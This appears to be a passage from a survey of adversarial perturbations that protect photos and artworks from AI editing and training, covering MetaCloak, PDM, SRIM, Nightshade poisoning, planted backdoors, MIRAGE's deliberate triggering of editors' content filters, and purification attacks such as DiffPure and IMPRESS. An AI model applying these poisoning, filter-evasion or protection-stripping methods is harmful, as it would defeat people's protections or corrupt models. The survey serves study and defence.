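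For flat images, Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen 96.4% of the time. They had full access to that classifier, whereas a protector usually doesn't have full access to the remover's model. They found that surviving a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A protector who limits the perturbation's size might therefore have to accept a weaker effect to gain robustness.

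How well a perturbation survives depends heavily on which transformations it was trained against. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, trained perturbations against one transformation at a time and tested each against 30. They measured the similarity between the swapped face and the real person, which was 0.52 without protection. Perturbations trained on noise lowered the similarity to between 0.27 and 0.32 when the remover added noise, but gave no protection when the remover blurred the picture (0.52 to 0.53). Training on blur lowered the similarity under blur to between 0.24 and 0.28. Training on one type, box blur, also worked well against noise and colour changes, while training on hue shifts gave almost no protection against any transformation.

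Drawing transformations at random, as EOT normally does, wastes steps on some and neglects others. Yao and colleagues trained a network by trial and error to choose the transformations for each picture, favouring those that made the perturbation most robust across a validation set. They report 26% higher average robustness than earlier methods. Their results support the view that perturbations can be built to survive, but also show its main condition, which is that the protector has to anticipate transformations such as blur.

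### MetaCloak

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCloak*, brought EOT to personalization. A remover who uses DreamBooth trains a model on the protected photographs, so the protector has to anticipate the result of that training. In principle this means choosing the perturbation that makes the trained model worst, where the trained model is itself the product of about a thousand steps on transformed copies of the protected photographs. Working gradients back through all those steps needs too much memory, so MetaCloak approximates:

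1. Fine-tune five surrogates on the clean photographs, stopping each at a different stage.
2. Pick one surrogate and train a copy of it for a single step on the current protected photographs.
3. Apply a random transformation to the photographs, and perturb them to raise the copy's denoising error.
4. Train the surrogate itself a little on the protected photographs, and go back to step 2, for 4,000 rounds.

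The five stages are meant to keep the perturbation from overfitting to one training run. The process took about three GPU hours at a perturbation budget of 11/255.

In the main test, the remover blurred, cropped, resized and sometimes flipped the photographs of 50 people before training. A face detector's average confidence that it had found a face in the generated images was 0.903 for unprotected photographs, 0.928 for PhotoGuard, 0.879 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.432 for MetaCloak. Most of MetaCloak's reduction came from the random transformations used in EOT. The score was 0.515 with the transformations but no pool of surrogates, and 0.787 with the pool but no transformations.

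The team also uploaded protected photographs to Replicate, a commercial model-training service whose preprocessing they didn't know. Models fully fine-tuned there on the protected photographs produced a detectable face 21.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for clean photographs. LoRA was more resistant to the protection, which Liu and colleagues attributed to its training fewer weights.

Three years later, Park and colleagues tested MetaCloak against a remover who uses LoRA. MetaCloak scored 0.321 on their likeness measure, against 0.406 for unprotected photographs, so the protection was weak even before any processing. After a JPEG save, the scores were 0.338 and 0.420. The gap had hardly changed (0.085 before, 0.082 after), whereas PhotoGuard's larger gap nearly vanished. EOT therefore worked as intended for MetaCloak, preserving what little protection it gave.

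### The protective diffusion model

Park and colleagues' own tool, the protective diffusion model (PDM), combines a stronger objective with training on processed pictures. The objective targets what they call the denoising residual r, the noise the model predicts during fine-tuning minus the real noise. The training loss is its squared length, ‖r‖². The gradient that updates the model's weights is 2Jᵀr, where J describes how the prediction depends on each weight being trained. J depends on whether the remover trains a LoRA add-on or the whole denoiser, but r is the same in both cases at the start of training, so the protector can target it without knowing which method the remover will use.

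PDM pushes the residuals of all protected pictures in one direction. The team chose a single target image, computed its average residual r_t once, and used it for everybody. The "target residual projection" loss, which the protector minimizes, is

−⟨r_p, r_t⟩ / ‖r_t‖

where r_p is the residual of the protected picture and ⟨r_p, r_t⟩ multiplies the two residuals entry by entry and adds up the products. This measures how far r_p extends along the target's direction and ignores everything else about it. If residuals had only two entries and the target pointed along the first, a residual of (3, 5) would count as 3, and only a larger first entry would improve the result.

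The more obvious objective, minimizing the squared distance between r_p and r_t, partly helps the remover, because that distance expands to ‖r_p‖² − 2⟨r_p, r_t⟩ + ‖r_t‖², and the first term is the remover's own training loss. At a budget of 8/255, faces protected this way scored 0.457, worse than the 0.406 for no protection, while the projection scored 0.134. The projection also needs a fairly large budget, since at 4/255 it lowered the score only to 0.338.

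PGD with this loss takes about ten seconds per picture. To make it faster, the team trained a generator in three stages:

1. They ran PGD on 5,000 faces and 5,000 artworks, varying the step size and the number of steps, and stored the perturbations.
2. They trained a small diffusion model to produce perturbations like these from random noise, given the picture to protect. Training one model to imitate the output of a slower process is called distillation.
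3. They went on training the model with the projection loss directly. Before computing the loss, they put each protected picture through a JPEG save, a shrink and re-enlargement, added noise or nothing, chosen at random.

This one-time work took about 34 GPU hours. Protecting a new picture then takes 1.04 seconds, compared with almost 28 minutes for MetaCloak on the same hardware.

The main comparison used 20 people and 20 artists, with four images each, at a perturbation budget of 12/255. The tests with processed pictures used the first ten people and first ten artists. For each person, the remover processed the four photographs, trained a LoRA add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated 16 images. The table gives the likeness scores, and lower scores mean better protection.

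| Processing before personalization | No protection | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak | PDM without stage 3's random processing | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.321 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.338 | 0.209 | 0.123 |
| Halving and re-enlarging (bilinear) | 0.415 | 0.404 | 0.339 | 0.292 | 0.176 |
| Halving and re-enlarging (Lanczos) | 0.400 | 0.393 | 0.315 | 0.204 | 0.141 |
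| WebP, quality 75 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.221 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Redrawing with the FLUX model | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.373 |

The PDM results are the best evidence that designers can make protection for faces survive light processing. Measured as the gap to unprotected photographs, PDM kept 88% of its protection after JPEG and at least 64% after every other light transformation. These included WebP, Gaussian blur and Lanczos resizing, which weren't used in training, although all three discard fine detail much as JPEG and ordinary resizing do. Training on processed pictures also strengthened the protection of unprocessed ones, improving their score from 0.100 to 0.070.

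Even without Stage 3's random processing, PDM beat MetaCloak after every light transformation, so the processing isn't the only reason for the result. A large part of the improvement since 2023 seems to come from better objectives.

The results for artists are much weaker. On a measure of similarity to the artist's style, unprotected artworks scored 0.414 and those protected with PDM scored 0.145. After JPEG compression the scores were 0.398 and 0.280, which is less than half of the original gap, and bilinear resizing left only 36% of the original gap. PDM still did better there than its rivals, most of which ended up close to the unprotected score or above it.

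At full strength, PDM's perturbations are also slightly more visible than those of the other methods. A weaker version was less visible on faces than all but one of the older methods, and it still scored 0.084 without processing, far below the best older score of 0.151.

PDM's perturbations partly worked on other models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, faces protected by PDM scored 0.076, against 0.454 for unprotected ones. On SDXL, which has a different encoder, they scored 0.461, against 0.662 for unprotected faces and at least 0.685 for faces protected by each older method tested. SDXL still imitated PDM-protected faces better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 imitated unprotected ones, which scored 0.406.

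The last two rows of the table cover regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the picture. Park and colleagues admit that regeneration removes most of the protection of every method they tested, including their own.

### Photographs of unknown size

In those tests, every picture stayed 512 by 512 pixels. A phone photograph may have 12 megapixels, and an AI editor first shrinks it to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. The owner doesn't know which editor somebody will use, so doesn't know the shrinking factor s, which could be anything from 1.7 to 7.1 for a 12-megapixel photograph. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* and built a tool for it, SRIM.

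They treat a perturbation as a mixture of patterns with different frequencies, where the highest frequency alternates at every pixel. Shrinking by a factor of 4 turns a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels into one that repeats every 4. A pattern that repeated every 4 pixels would now have to fit into a single pixel, so it disappears. The editor's encoder also responds to some frequencies more than others. A transfer function g records how strongly it responds to each frequency in the picture it receives. With ω for a frequency in the original photograph, the effect of the perturbation at factor s is

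D_s² = ∫ |δ̂(ω)|² g(s|ω|)² dω, over |ω| ≤ 1/s

where |δ̂(ω)|² is the perturbation's energy at that frequency, and 1 is the highest frequency in the original. The limit 1/s removes the patterns that are too fine to survive, and g(s|ω|) appears because shrinking makes the remaining patterns s times finer relative to the new pixels.

The formula explains why older approaches fail. PGD at full resolution spreads energy almost evenly over all frequencies, and shrinking the image by a factor of s keeps only 1/s² of that energy, or a sixteenth at a factor of 4. Computing the perturbation on a one-megapixel copy and then enlarging it puts the energy at frequencies that suit only one size. At other sizes, the patterns are either lost or shifted to frequencies where the encoder hardly responds. One earlier method applied this way changed edits by 0.189 on the LPIPS scale at a factor of 2, but only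 0.077 at a factor of 8.

EOT over random sizes is the standard remedy. It helps, but it maximizes the average effect, which can be high even when one size has almost no protection. Suppose one perturbation has effects of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 at three sizes, and another has 0.4 at all three. EOT chooses the first because its average is higher (0.43), although the photograph is nearly unprotected at the third size. In Guo and colleagues' model, putting all the energy at a single frequency gives the best average, but a wide enough range of sizes always includes one that makes that frequency useless.

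SRIM instead maximizes the smallest effect over the whole range, max over δ of min over s of D_s(δ), which would favour the second perturbation. Checking every size at every step would be slow, so it works as follows:

1. Choose a few sizes that cover the range, each 1.4 times the next, which gives six for a 12-megapixel photograph.
2. Keep a running estimate of the perturbation's effect at each size.
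3. At each step, pick one size at random, with higher odds for sizes where the effect is currently weak.
4. Shrink the photograph to roughly that size, take one PGD step to increase the effect there, and update the estimate.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the best achievable worst case declines only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest factors. Some loss is unavoidable when the owner has to cover many sizes, but a much wider range adds only a little more loss.

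The test used 160 photographs, with a median of 11.3 megapixels, and a perturbation budget of only 4/255. The edit instructions were to turn the photograph into a watercolour painting or to make it snowy winter. On FLUX.2-klein, an editor from 2026, SRIM's lowest score at any size was 0.463, compared with 0.192 for the best older method with EOT. On FLUX.2-dev, a far larger model with the same encoder, the figures were 0.386 and 0.166. These scores measure how much the edit differs from the edit of the clean photograph. As Dong and colleagues pointed out, two different edits can both succeed, so a high score doesn't prove that the edit failed. SRIM also needs the encoder that the editor uses, which is public for these models.

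Focusing on the weakest size accounts for less of the improvement than the paper suggests. Combining the paper's own loss, which pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from the original, with ordinary EOT already gave a worst case of 0.382 on FLUX.2-klein. About 70% of the improvement over older methods therefore came from the loss. In a smaller test, picking the six sizes almost uniformly gave a worst case of 0.406, slightly better than the 0.398 from favouring weak ones. Including the extreme sizes and sampling them as often as the rest seems to be enough.

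### Ordinary processing and deliberate removal

Websites resize and compress uploads using a short list of known operations, without trying to remove perturbations or changing the operations when a perturbation survives. A protector can simulate these operations, and the results of PDM and SRIM show that doing so preserves much of the protection that older tools lose. The claim that any JPEG save or resize defeats a perturbation is therefore out of date, at least for faces.

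The evidence is thinner for several operations in a row, which most shared photographs go through. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older protections against a JPEG save at quality 75 followed by a halving of the image size. Most of its tests measure the structural similarity between the edits of protected and clean photographs, where 1 means identical edits and no protection. For DF-RAP, a tool designed to survive compression on social networks, similarity rose from 0.513 without processing to 0.676 after JPEG and 0.881 after both operations.

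Sun and colleagues conclude that designing for one transformation isn't enough when several are applied in sequence. That may be true, but the sequence added little here, since halving alone had already raised DF-RAP's similarity to 0.853. DF-RAP's designers had prepared for compression but not resizing, the kind of omission the engineering view predicts. FaceLock, another tool in the same test, held up fairly well, with its similarity rising from 0.520 to 0.602.

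SRIM has the opposite gap, since its optimization includes resizing but not JPEG. When Guo and colleagues shrank the protected photographs and then compressed them at quality 75, as many websites presumably do, SRIM's worst case fell from 0.398 to 0.150. It lost most of its effect but remained ahead of the older methods, which scored 0.101 or less. Park and colleagues tested each operation only separately. MetaCloak has the most encouraging result for a sequence of operations. After JPEG, blurring, cropping and resizing, its face-detection score was 0.616, well below the 0.903 for clean photographs, though this test used full fine-tuning, not LoRA. Designers could include whole sequences in EOT, and these results give no reason to think that would fail.

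Deliberate removal is a harder test because the remover picks the operation. PDM's score of 0.123 after JPEG doesn't matter if the remover can use noisy upscaling instead and get 0.411, slightly above the 0.408 for an unprotected person. Removal can also take little extra effort. Sun and colleagues' own removal tool takes about 1.3 seconds to compress and shrink a portrait, then restore the face with ready-made enlargement software.

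## The view that protection can work without being impossible to remove

A perturbation that somebody can remove may still be worth adding. One argument is that removal takes money, time or skill, so some people who would misuse an unprotected picture won't bother with a protected one. The other is that a company running an image editor can refuse to edit protected pictures.

### Raising the price of misuse

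Salman and colleagues point out that skilled people could already fake photographs in Photoshop, and that the new danger is how easy faking them has become. They intended PhotoGuard's immunization to make malicious editing harder, and never promised to make it impossible. By this standard, PhotoGuard succeeds if a forger needs an afternoon for an edit that would otherwise take a minute.

The Glaze team is similarly modest about how long its tool will last. The developers warn on their website that a future algorithm may overcome the protection on artworks already posted. They hope to protect artists until laws catch up, and they keep the code closed to make removal methods harder to design. They also compare Glaze, in a reply to critics, to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them.

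Nightshade, from the same team, relies entirely on deterrence. Its developers say they want "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing pictures becomes a realistic alternative (MediaNama, 2024). Shawn Shan, the lead student author, told Keegan (2023) that the tool should give companies a reason to work with artists. Ben Zhao, another of the developers, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so nobody steals it from the office fridge.

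### How few poisoned pictures are enough

Poisoning a large image generator used to look hopeless. According to Shan and colleagues, earlier attacks typically needed poisoned samples amounting to nearly 20% of the training set, which would be 120 million pictures in a dataset of 600 million. Nightshade needs far fewer because it attacks one concept at a time, and most concepts appear in only a small share of the captions. It works roughly like this:

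1. The artist confirms a one-word tag for the picture, such as "car", and posts the picture with that word in the caption or nearby.
2. The tool assigns a wrong concept, such as "cow". It should be the same one for everybody's pictures of cars.
3. An image generator draws a typical cow.
4. The tool searches for a perturbation that brings the features of the car picture close to those of the cow, while a limit on visible change keeps it looking like a car.
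5. A company scrapes the picture with its caption and trains on both, so its model connects the word "car" with the features of a cow.

Step 2 matters because poisoned pictures that pulled the model towards cows, boats and trees would partly cancel each other out, much as scattered errors did in Park and colleagues' tests with faces.

Shan and colleagues found that 50 poisoned pictures made the models they tested produce the wrong concept most of the time, and 200 did so in more than 80% of cases. One graphics card could make a poisoned picture in 94 seconds, or 100 in under three hours. The damage spread to related concepts, so poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons. After the team poisoned 250 concepts in one model, that model produced poor pictures even for prompts that nobody had targeted.

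These counts come from models that were public in 2023, and they don't apply to every concept. Shan and colleagues found that poisoned pictures had to number about 2% of a concept's clean ones. A niche concept with 5,000 clean pictures would therefore need 100 poisoned ones, which a few dozen artists could supply. A common concept with 240,000 would need 4,800, which would take an organized campaign.

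### Filtering the training data

A company could try to find the poisoned pictures before training. Shan and colleagues tested several ways to do this, including a filter that discards pictures on which the model's loss is unusually high. The filter caught fewer than half of the poisoned pictures, and the rest were still enough to corrupt the concept. A company that discovers the problem only after training can do little except go back to an older version of the model, because methods for making a model forget particular data don't work well at this scale.

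They also argue that any better filter would have to be very fast. At one second per picture, a single processor would take almost 32 years to filter a billion pictures. But a thousand processors would finish in under 12 days, and the largest AI companies have far more than that. Mistakes may be a bigger problem. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of clean pictures would throw away 10 million out of a billion, and each new kind of poison might need another filter that makes its own mistakes.

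Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would help artists even if companies could always detect it, because it would work as a "do-not-train" mark that companies have a selfish reason to obey. Websites can already ask companies not to scrape them, and artists can join opt-out lists, but a company can ignore both. If it trains on poisoned pictures, it damages its own model. If it detects the poison and discards the pictures, the artist's work stays out of the training data, as the artist wanted.

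But the company can also clean the picture and train on it. According to the University of Cambridge, the removal program LightShed detects Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and strips it out. The mark keeps a picture out of the training data only if cleaning it costs more than the picture is worth to the company.

The official Nightshade user guide also does not fit well with the do-not-train argument. It recommends against labelling pictures as "Nightshaded", because companies would then filter them out, which would defeat the purpose of the poison. An artist who only wants to be left out of training should welcome that filtering. The advice makes sense if the purpose is to damage models until companies start paying for licences, which requires companies to train on the poisoned pictures.

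Having to discard poisoned pictures puts little pressure on a company unless it needs them. Spawning reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that owners had opted 80 million images out of AI training through its scheme. If all of those were poisoned, a company with five billion pictures could discard them and lose 1.6% of its data. Shan also told Keegan that Nightshade affects only pictures that companies scrape in the future, so a company can keep using its older collections.

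### Twenty pictures or a billion

Deterrence depends on how much removal costs and how much the pictures are worth to the remover. Suppose removal costs a fixed amount per picture. One remover is a forger who wants to copy an artist's style from 20 pictures, and another is a company that has scraped a billion. The table uses two prices. The first is an assumed one cent per picture. The second is the cost of renting a graphics card, at an assumed $2 an hour, for the 1.3 seconds that Sun and colleagues' removal tool takes per portrait.

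| Price of removal | Forger with 20 pictures | Scraper with a billion pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per picture | 20 cents | $10 million |
| 0.07 cents per picture | 1.4 cents | about $720,000 |

The main appeal of the deterrence argument is that a company scraping a billion pictures would pay 50 million times as much to clean them as a forger would pay to clean 20 by one artist. But either will pay for removal whenever a picture is worth more to them than the cost of cleaning it. One more picture among a billion may be worth less than a cent to the company, and an unprotected picture would do just as well, so a cost of one cent could be enough to make it leave the protected picture out. The forger can't substitute other pictures, since only that artist's work shows that artist's style. If the forged style is worth $100, each of the 20 pictures is worth $5, which is 500 times the higher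 removal price of one cent.

The table also overstates the scraper's costs, because a company with a good detector has to clean only the protected pictures. If 1% of the billion pictures are protected, cleaning them at one cent each costs $100,000, plus the cost of running the detector. Protection can therefore deter a large company only if a great many people use it. People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, but downloads don't show how many protected pictures are online.

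Protecting images also takes time. Spawning found that an early version of Glaze needed 20 minutes per picture on a fast laptop. At that speed, an artist would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes protecting 20 pictures that Sun and colleagues' tool could process in 26 seconds. Protecting all 80 million images in Spawning's scheme would take 26.6 million hours of computing, and owners would have to repeat it whenever a new removal method forced an update. Spawning was promoting opt-outs as an alternative, so it had a reason to emphasize this burden. Newer tools, such as Park and colleagues' one-second generator, are also much faster.

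### Misuse aimed at one person

The comparison above suggests that deterrence is weakest when misuse targets a particular person, as the most serious misuse usually does. In MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, Salman gives blackmail and the bullying of schoolchildren as reasons for building PhotoGuard. A blackmailer may need only one photograph, but it must show the victim.

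Hönig and colleagues found that existing tools such as image upscalers are enough to copy a protected artist's style with little effort. This weakens one possible defense of deterrence, which is that money is the wrong measure because most blackmailers and bullies don't know how to remove a perturbation. Only the first remover needs the full skill, because once somebody has found a working method and posted a script, everyone else can download it.

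Spawning reported bypassing an early version of Glaze in less than an hour, but its test was weak. It used eight paintings by Salvador Dalí and judged the results by its own impression, and it thought that even the model trained on protected paintings conveyed Dalí's style. The Glaze developers say their tool is less effective for styles that base models can already imitate, which presumably include Dalí's.

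Deterrence is more plausible against casual misuse. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to an editing app, gets a ruined picture and loses interest has been deterred, even if an expert could have removed the protection in seconds. Such people may far outnumber determined forgers, but neither Salman and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues measured how many would give up. The perturbation also has to survive the app's own processing. If the app shrinks and compresses every upload, it may remove an older perturbation without any effort from the teenager.

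### Asking developers to keep pictures protected

Salman and colleagues thought that immunization couldn't rely on deterrence alone, because no perturbation will work on every future model. They proposed that the companies that build image generators should help to protect pictures from them:

1. The developer offers a service that adds a perturbation to people's photographs, computed against the developer's own model.
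2. People, or the websites that host their photographs, use the service before publishing anything.
3. When the developer trains a new model, it plants the old perturbations as backdoors. A backdoor is a reaction that a model learns during training and shows only when the input contains a certain trigger.
4. The new model therefore fails to edit photographs that people protected years earlier.

The developer could plant a backdoor by training the model on protected photographs paired with useless results, such as a grey picture. Salman and colleagues call this "forward compatibility".

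Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that face cloaks fail because the protector has to act first, and a better model can later defeat the cloak. Under the proposal, the company that builds the better model works with the protector and can make the model respond to old perturbations. This suits image editing, where a company gains little from harmful edits and risks its reputation by allowing them, but not facial recognition or the scraping of artworks, where the company wants to use the protected pictures.

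Florian Tramèr, who worked on both the attack on face cloaks and the later one on artists' tools, was fairly positive about this part of the idea. He told MIT EECS that developers have strong incentives to offer such protection and that the law might one day require it. He also pointed out that once people have used a company's perturbation on their photographs, it has to withstand motivated attackers who may have better models than the company had at the time. The developer can train its next model to recognize an old trigger, but that doesn't help if somebody removes the trigger before uploading the photograph.

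Every important developer would also have to take part. A forger can switch to an editor whose developer refused, or keep using an old model that has no backdoor. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to train the backdoor out. Salman and colleagues suggest that governments might have to compel cooperation, and Salman told MIT EECS that policymakers should consider requiring companies to protect users' pictures.

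A cooperative company can sometimes protect artists without a perturbation. After OpenAI's new image model set off a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli in March 2025, the company announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists, according to the University of Cambridge. Because this kind of safeguard works on the text of the request, it also covers artists who have never protected a picture. However, it can't help the company recognize a private person's photograph, as a mark in the picture could.

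### Setting off the editor's own filter

MIRAGE, from June 2026, protects photographs by using providers' own content checks, without their cooperation. Nasery and colleagues make harmless photographs fail a commercial editor's check for forbidden content, so the editor refuses to edit them, whatever the prompt.

Their method uses public models as surrogates for the companies' filters and works as follows:

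1. Read the terms of use of OpenAI, Google and xAI to find out which kinds of content all of them prohibit.
2. Collect a few examples of one kind. The main tests used five images and three short texts representing sexually explicit content.
3. Turn the photograph and the examples into embeddings with a group of eight public models, most of them similar to CLIP.
4. Search for a perturbation that brings the photograph's embedding closer to those of the examples in all eight models.

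The search maximizes

Σᵢ φᵢ(*x* + δ) over δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε

where φᵢ is the average cosine similarity between the perturbed photograph and the forbidden examples in model *i*. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Most of these public models accept only small pictures, so each step of the search uses a shrunken copy of the whole photograph and 16 small patches at full resolution. Without the patches, refusals by xAI's editor fell from 75% to 17% at a budget of 8/255. The search also applies random crops, resizing, blur, flips and JPEG compression, as in expectation over transformation. It runs for 5,000 steps and takes about 15 minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

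The team tested 148 pictures on the three companies' editors, using a budget of 16/255. It also tested several earlier methods. For those that needed a surrogate, it used FLUX.2-klein, an open-weight editor, meaning that anybody can download and run it. TDAE is a recent method designed to transfer between models, and SquareAttack repeatedly queries OpenAI's public moderation service instead of using gradients. The table shows how often each method prevented a successful edit.

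| Method | OpenAI GPT-Image-2 | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | xAI Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, full version | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| SquareAttack | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The earlier methods did so badly that they may have had no effect. For most of them, an AI judge decided whether each edit had followed the instruction and preserved the subject. Commercial editors sometimes fail at that with clean photographs too, but the results don't report how often. PhotoGuard's low scores also suggest that none of the three companies has adopted Salman and colleagues' proposal for PhotoGuard's own perturbations.

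MIRAGE needs a large budget. In a test with 48 photographs of people, a budget of 4/255 made OpenAI's editor refuse 50% of the photographs, Google's 17% and xAI's 23%. At 8/255 the rates were 90%, 75% and 77%, and at 16/255 all three editors refused every photograph. Nasery and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible but acknowledge that larger budgets leave visible artifacts. The 16/255 budget is double the 8/255 used in their own smaller test.

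Light transformations did little to remove the protection. All three editors still refused every photograph after JPEG compression at quality 50, blurring, halving or a simulated screenshot. The most effective simple change was a square crop with added contrast and sharpening, but the editors still refused 73% to 77% of the photographs.

Nasery and colleagues did much better by using their knowledge of the method. They ran the search in reverse on four public models, pushing the photograph's embedding away from the forbidden examples. Refusals fell to 8% at OpenAI, 10% at Google and 6% at xAI. The reversed search took 2,000 steps and used less computation than the protection had. It sometimes damaged the face. If edits that no longer showed the same person count as protected, OpenAI's figure rises to 48%, but the other two stay below 15%. MIRAGE fits the deterrence argument quite well because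 it stops people who only know how to upload a photograph, though an expert can defeat it in minutes.

### Editors without a filter

A forger can avoid MIRAGE by using an open-weight editor, which runs on the forger's own computer and doesn't have to check the photograph first. Nasery and colleagues call this the most potent attack on their method, and found that MIRAGE gave very little protection against it. They suggest adding PhotoGuard's objective to the search, so that one perturbation both sets off commercial filters and spoils edits by a local model. Their examples show this working with FLUX.2-klein, but they give no success rates, and the protector has to guess which local model the forger will use.

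Nasery and colleagues concentrated on commercial editors because these produce better pictures. Forcing a forger to use a weaker editor helps if the forgery has to fool people, as with a fake photograph of a politician. It helps less against sexual images made to humiliate somebody, which can do harm even when they look fake. Commercial editors already prohibit many requests for such images, so people who want them have a reason to use open-weight editors anyway. But these rules don't always work. Nasery and colleagues cite press reports from 2026 that Grok was still producing sexualized images of people, and MIRAGE could have blocked some of those edits.

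### What false refusals cost

MIRAGE also blocks harmless edits because the filter can't distinguish forgers from other users. The owner can keep an unprotected original, but a friend who tries to brighten a shared copy is refused and sees a message about prohibited content.

Nasery and colleagues expect companies to tolerate this, since wrongly refusing an edit harms a company much less than producing something illegal. They don't measure the harm to users. Their argument is reasonable while few people use MIRAGE. If millions of ordinary photographs set off the filters, companies would get complaints from paying customers and could train their filters on MIRAGE's output, which anyone who implements the published method can produce. Even if a company did this only to fix a fault, it would also remove the protection from every photograph that people had already posted. Even without a deliberate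 response, MIRAGE's success rate against Grok changed considerably between early and mid-June 2026, perhaps because xAI had updated its system without announcing it.

The choice of forbidden content creates another risk. MIRAGE works best when it makes a photograph look sexually explicit to the filter. With violent content as the target, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 73% at OpenAI and 27% at Google, though xAI's editor still refused 96%. Social networks also scan uploads for sexual content, possibly with similar models, so a protected photograph might be taken down or lead to a suspended account. The danger is greater for parents, because an automated system might flag a picture of their child as sexual. Nasery and colleagues didn't test for these risks. The kind of agreed mark that Salman and colleagues proposed would avoid them, because an editor could refuse to alter a family photograph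 without classifying it as pornography.

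## Whether regenerating an image removes its protection

Redrawing an image with a generative model weakens protective perturbations much more than JPEG compression or resizing does, because the model adds new information instead of only discarding it. PDM, the tool that kept most of its protection for faces after compression and resizing, lost nearly all of it when an image upscaler redrew the photographs.

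Regeneration is one kind of purification, which is any processing that aims to strip out a perturbation while keeping the content.

### How DiffPure works

The best-known method began as a defence. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, wanted to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers, so they cleaned each picture with a diffusion model before the classifier received it. Their method, DiffPure, requires no knowledge of how the attacker made the perturbation. That suits a remover too, who often can't tell which tool an artist used. It works as follows:

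1. Scale the protected picture so that its pixel values run from −1 to 1.
2. Choose α, the share of the picture's variance to keep.
3. Multiply every value by √α, and add random noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − α).
4. Give the noisy picture to a diffusion model trained on ordinary images, which removes the noise in small steps, as it does when it generates a picture from scratch.

Step 3 turns the protected picture *x* + δ into

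√α · (*x* + δ) + √(1 − α) · z

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. AI editors also start from a noisy version of the photograph, so DiffPure is roughly an edit that asks for no change. Hönig and colleagues point out that running Stable Diffusion's ordinary editing mode with an empty prompt amounts to the same thing.

Choosing α is difficult because a value close to 1 leaves the picture nearly intact, so the model may keep the perturbation, while a value close to 0 leaves so little of the picture that the model generates a different one. Nie and colleagues expected the best setting to add fairly little noise, because perturbations are small and local while the features that make a picture recognizable are large.

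They support this with two theorems, but both are limited. The first shows that clean and perturbed pictures become statistically more alike as the noise increases. It gives no rate, so a remover can't use it to work out how much noise is enough. The second puts an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the clean one. That limit is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is lowest when the remover adds no noise and leaves the perturbation in place. It is useful as a warning about lost detail, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the perturbation is removed.

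### Why the noise isn't enough

It is tempting to think that the noise simply drowns the perturbation. Some arithmetic shows otherwise.

A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values. Each lies on a scale from −1 to 1, which is two units wide, so a budget of 12/255 allows each value to change by about 0.09. If the remover keeps 90% of the variance, the noise it adds has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. That is more than three times the perturbation, so nobody could reliably tell from a single value which way the protector had moved it.

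The perturbation is much stronger relative to the noise when all the values are combined. Suppose the perturbation changes every value by the maximum allowed, and somebody who knows the protector's pattern of pluses and minuses adds up the changes, flipping the sign wherever the pattern has a minus. The perturbation contributes about 0.089 per value (slightly less than before, because of the scaling), or roughly 70,000 in total. The noise is as often positive as negative, so it mostly cancels out and typically contributes a total of about 280. Along its own direction, the perturbation is still 250 times as strong as the noise.

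Few tools change every value by the maximum allowed. With a more typical change of four or five levels out of 255, the ratio would be between 80 and 100, which is still very large. To bring the ratio of 250 down to 1 with noise alone, the remover would have to keep only about 0.014% of the picture's variance, which would destroy the picture.

So the pattern survives the added noise, and the denoiser does much of the removal. The denoiser was trained on ordinary pictures, and it redraws each area to look like the skin, sky or brushwork in them. These are unlikely to contain a faint computed speckle, so the denoiser tends to remove it with the rest of the noise.

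If this is right, the quality of the denoiser should matter a great deal, and some evidence suggests that it does. Mist's developers reported that their perturbations withstood DiffPure. Hönig and colleagues found that this test had used an outdated, low-resolution model, and that a more recent one removed far more of the protection.

### IMPRESS

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the first purification method aimed specifically at artists' tools in *IMPRESS*. They noticed that encoding and then decoding a picture with an image generator changes protected pictures more than clean ones. A clean painting comes back almost the same, but a Monet protected with Glaze came back visibly altered because Glaze had moved its latent towards another style.

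IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture that looks like the protected one but comes back unchanged. It minimizes

‖*y* − D(E(*y*))‖² + λ · max( LPIPS(*y*, *x* + δ) − b, 0 )

over *y*, the purified picture. E and D are the encoder and decoder. The second term penalizes *y* if it looks too different from the protected picture, with b as the permitted difference and λ as the weight of the penalty.

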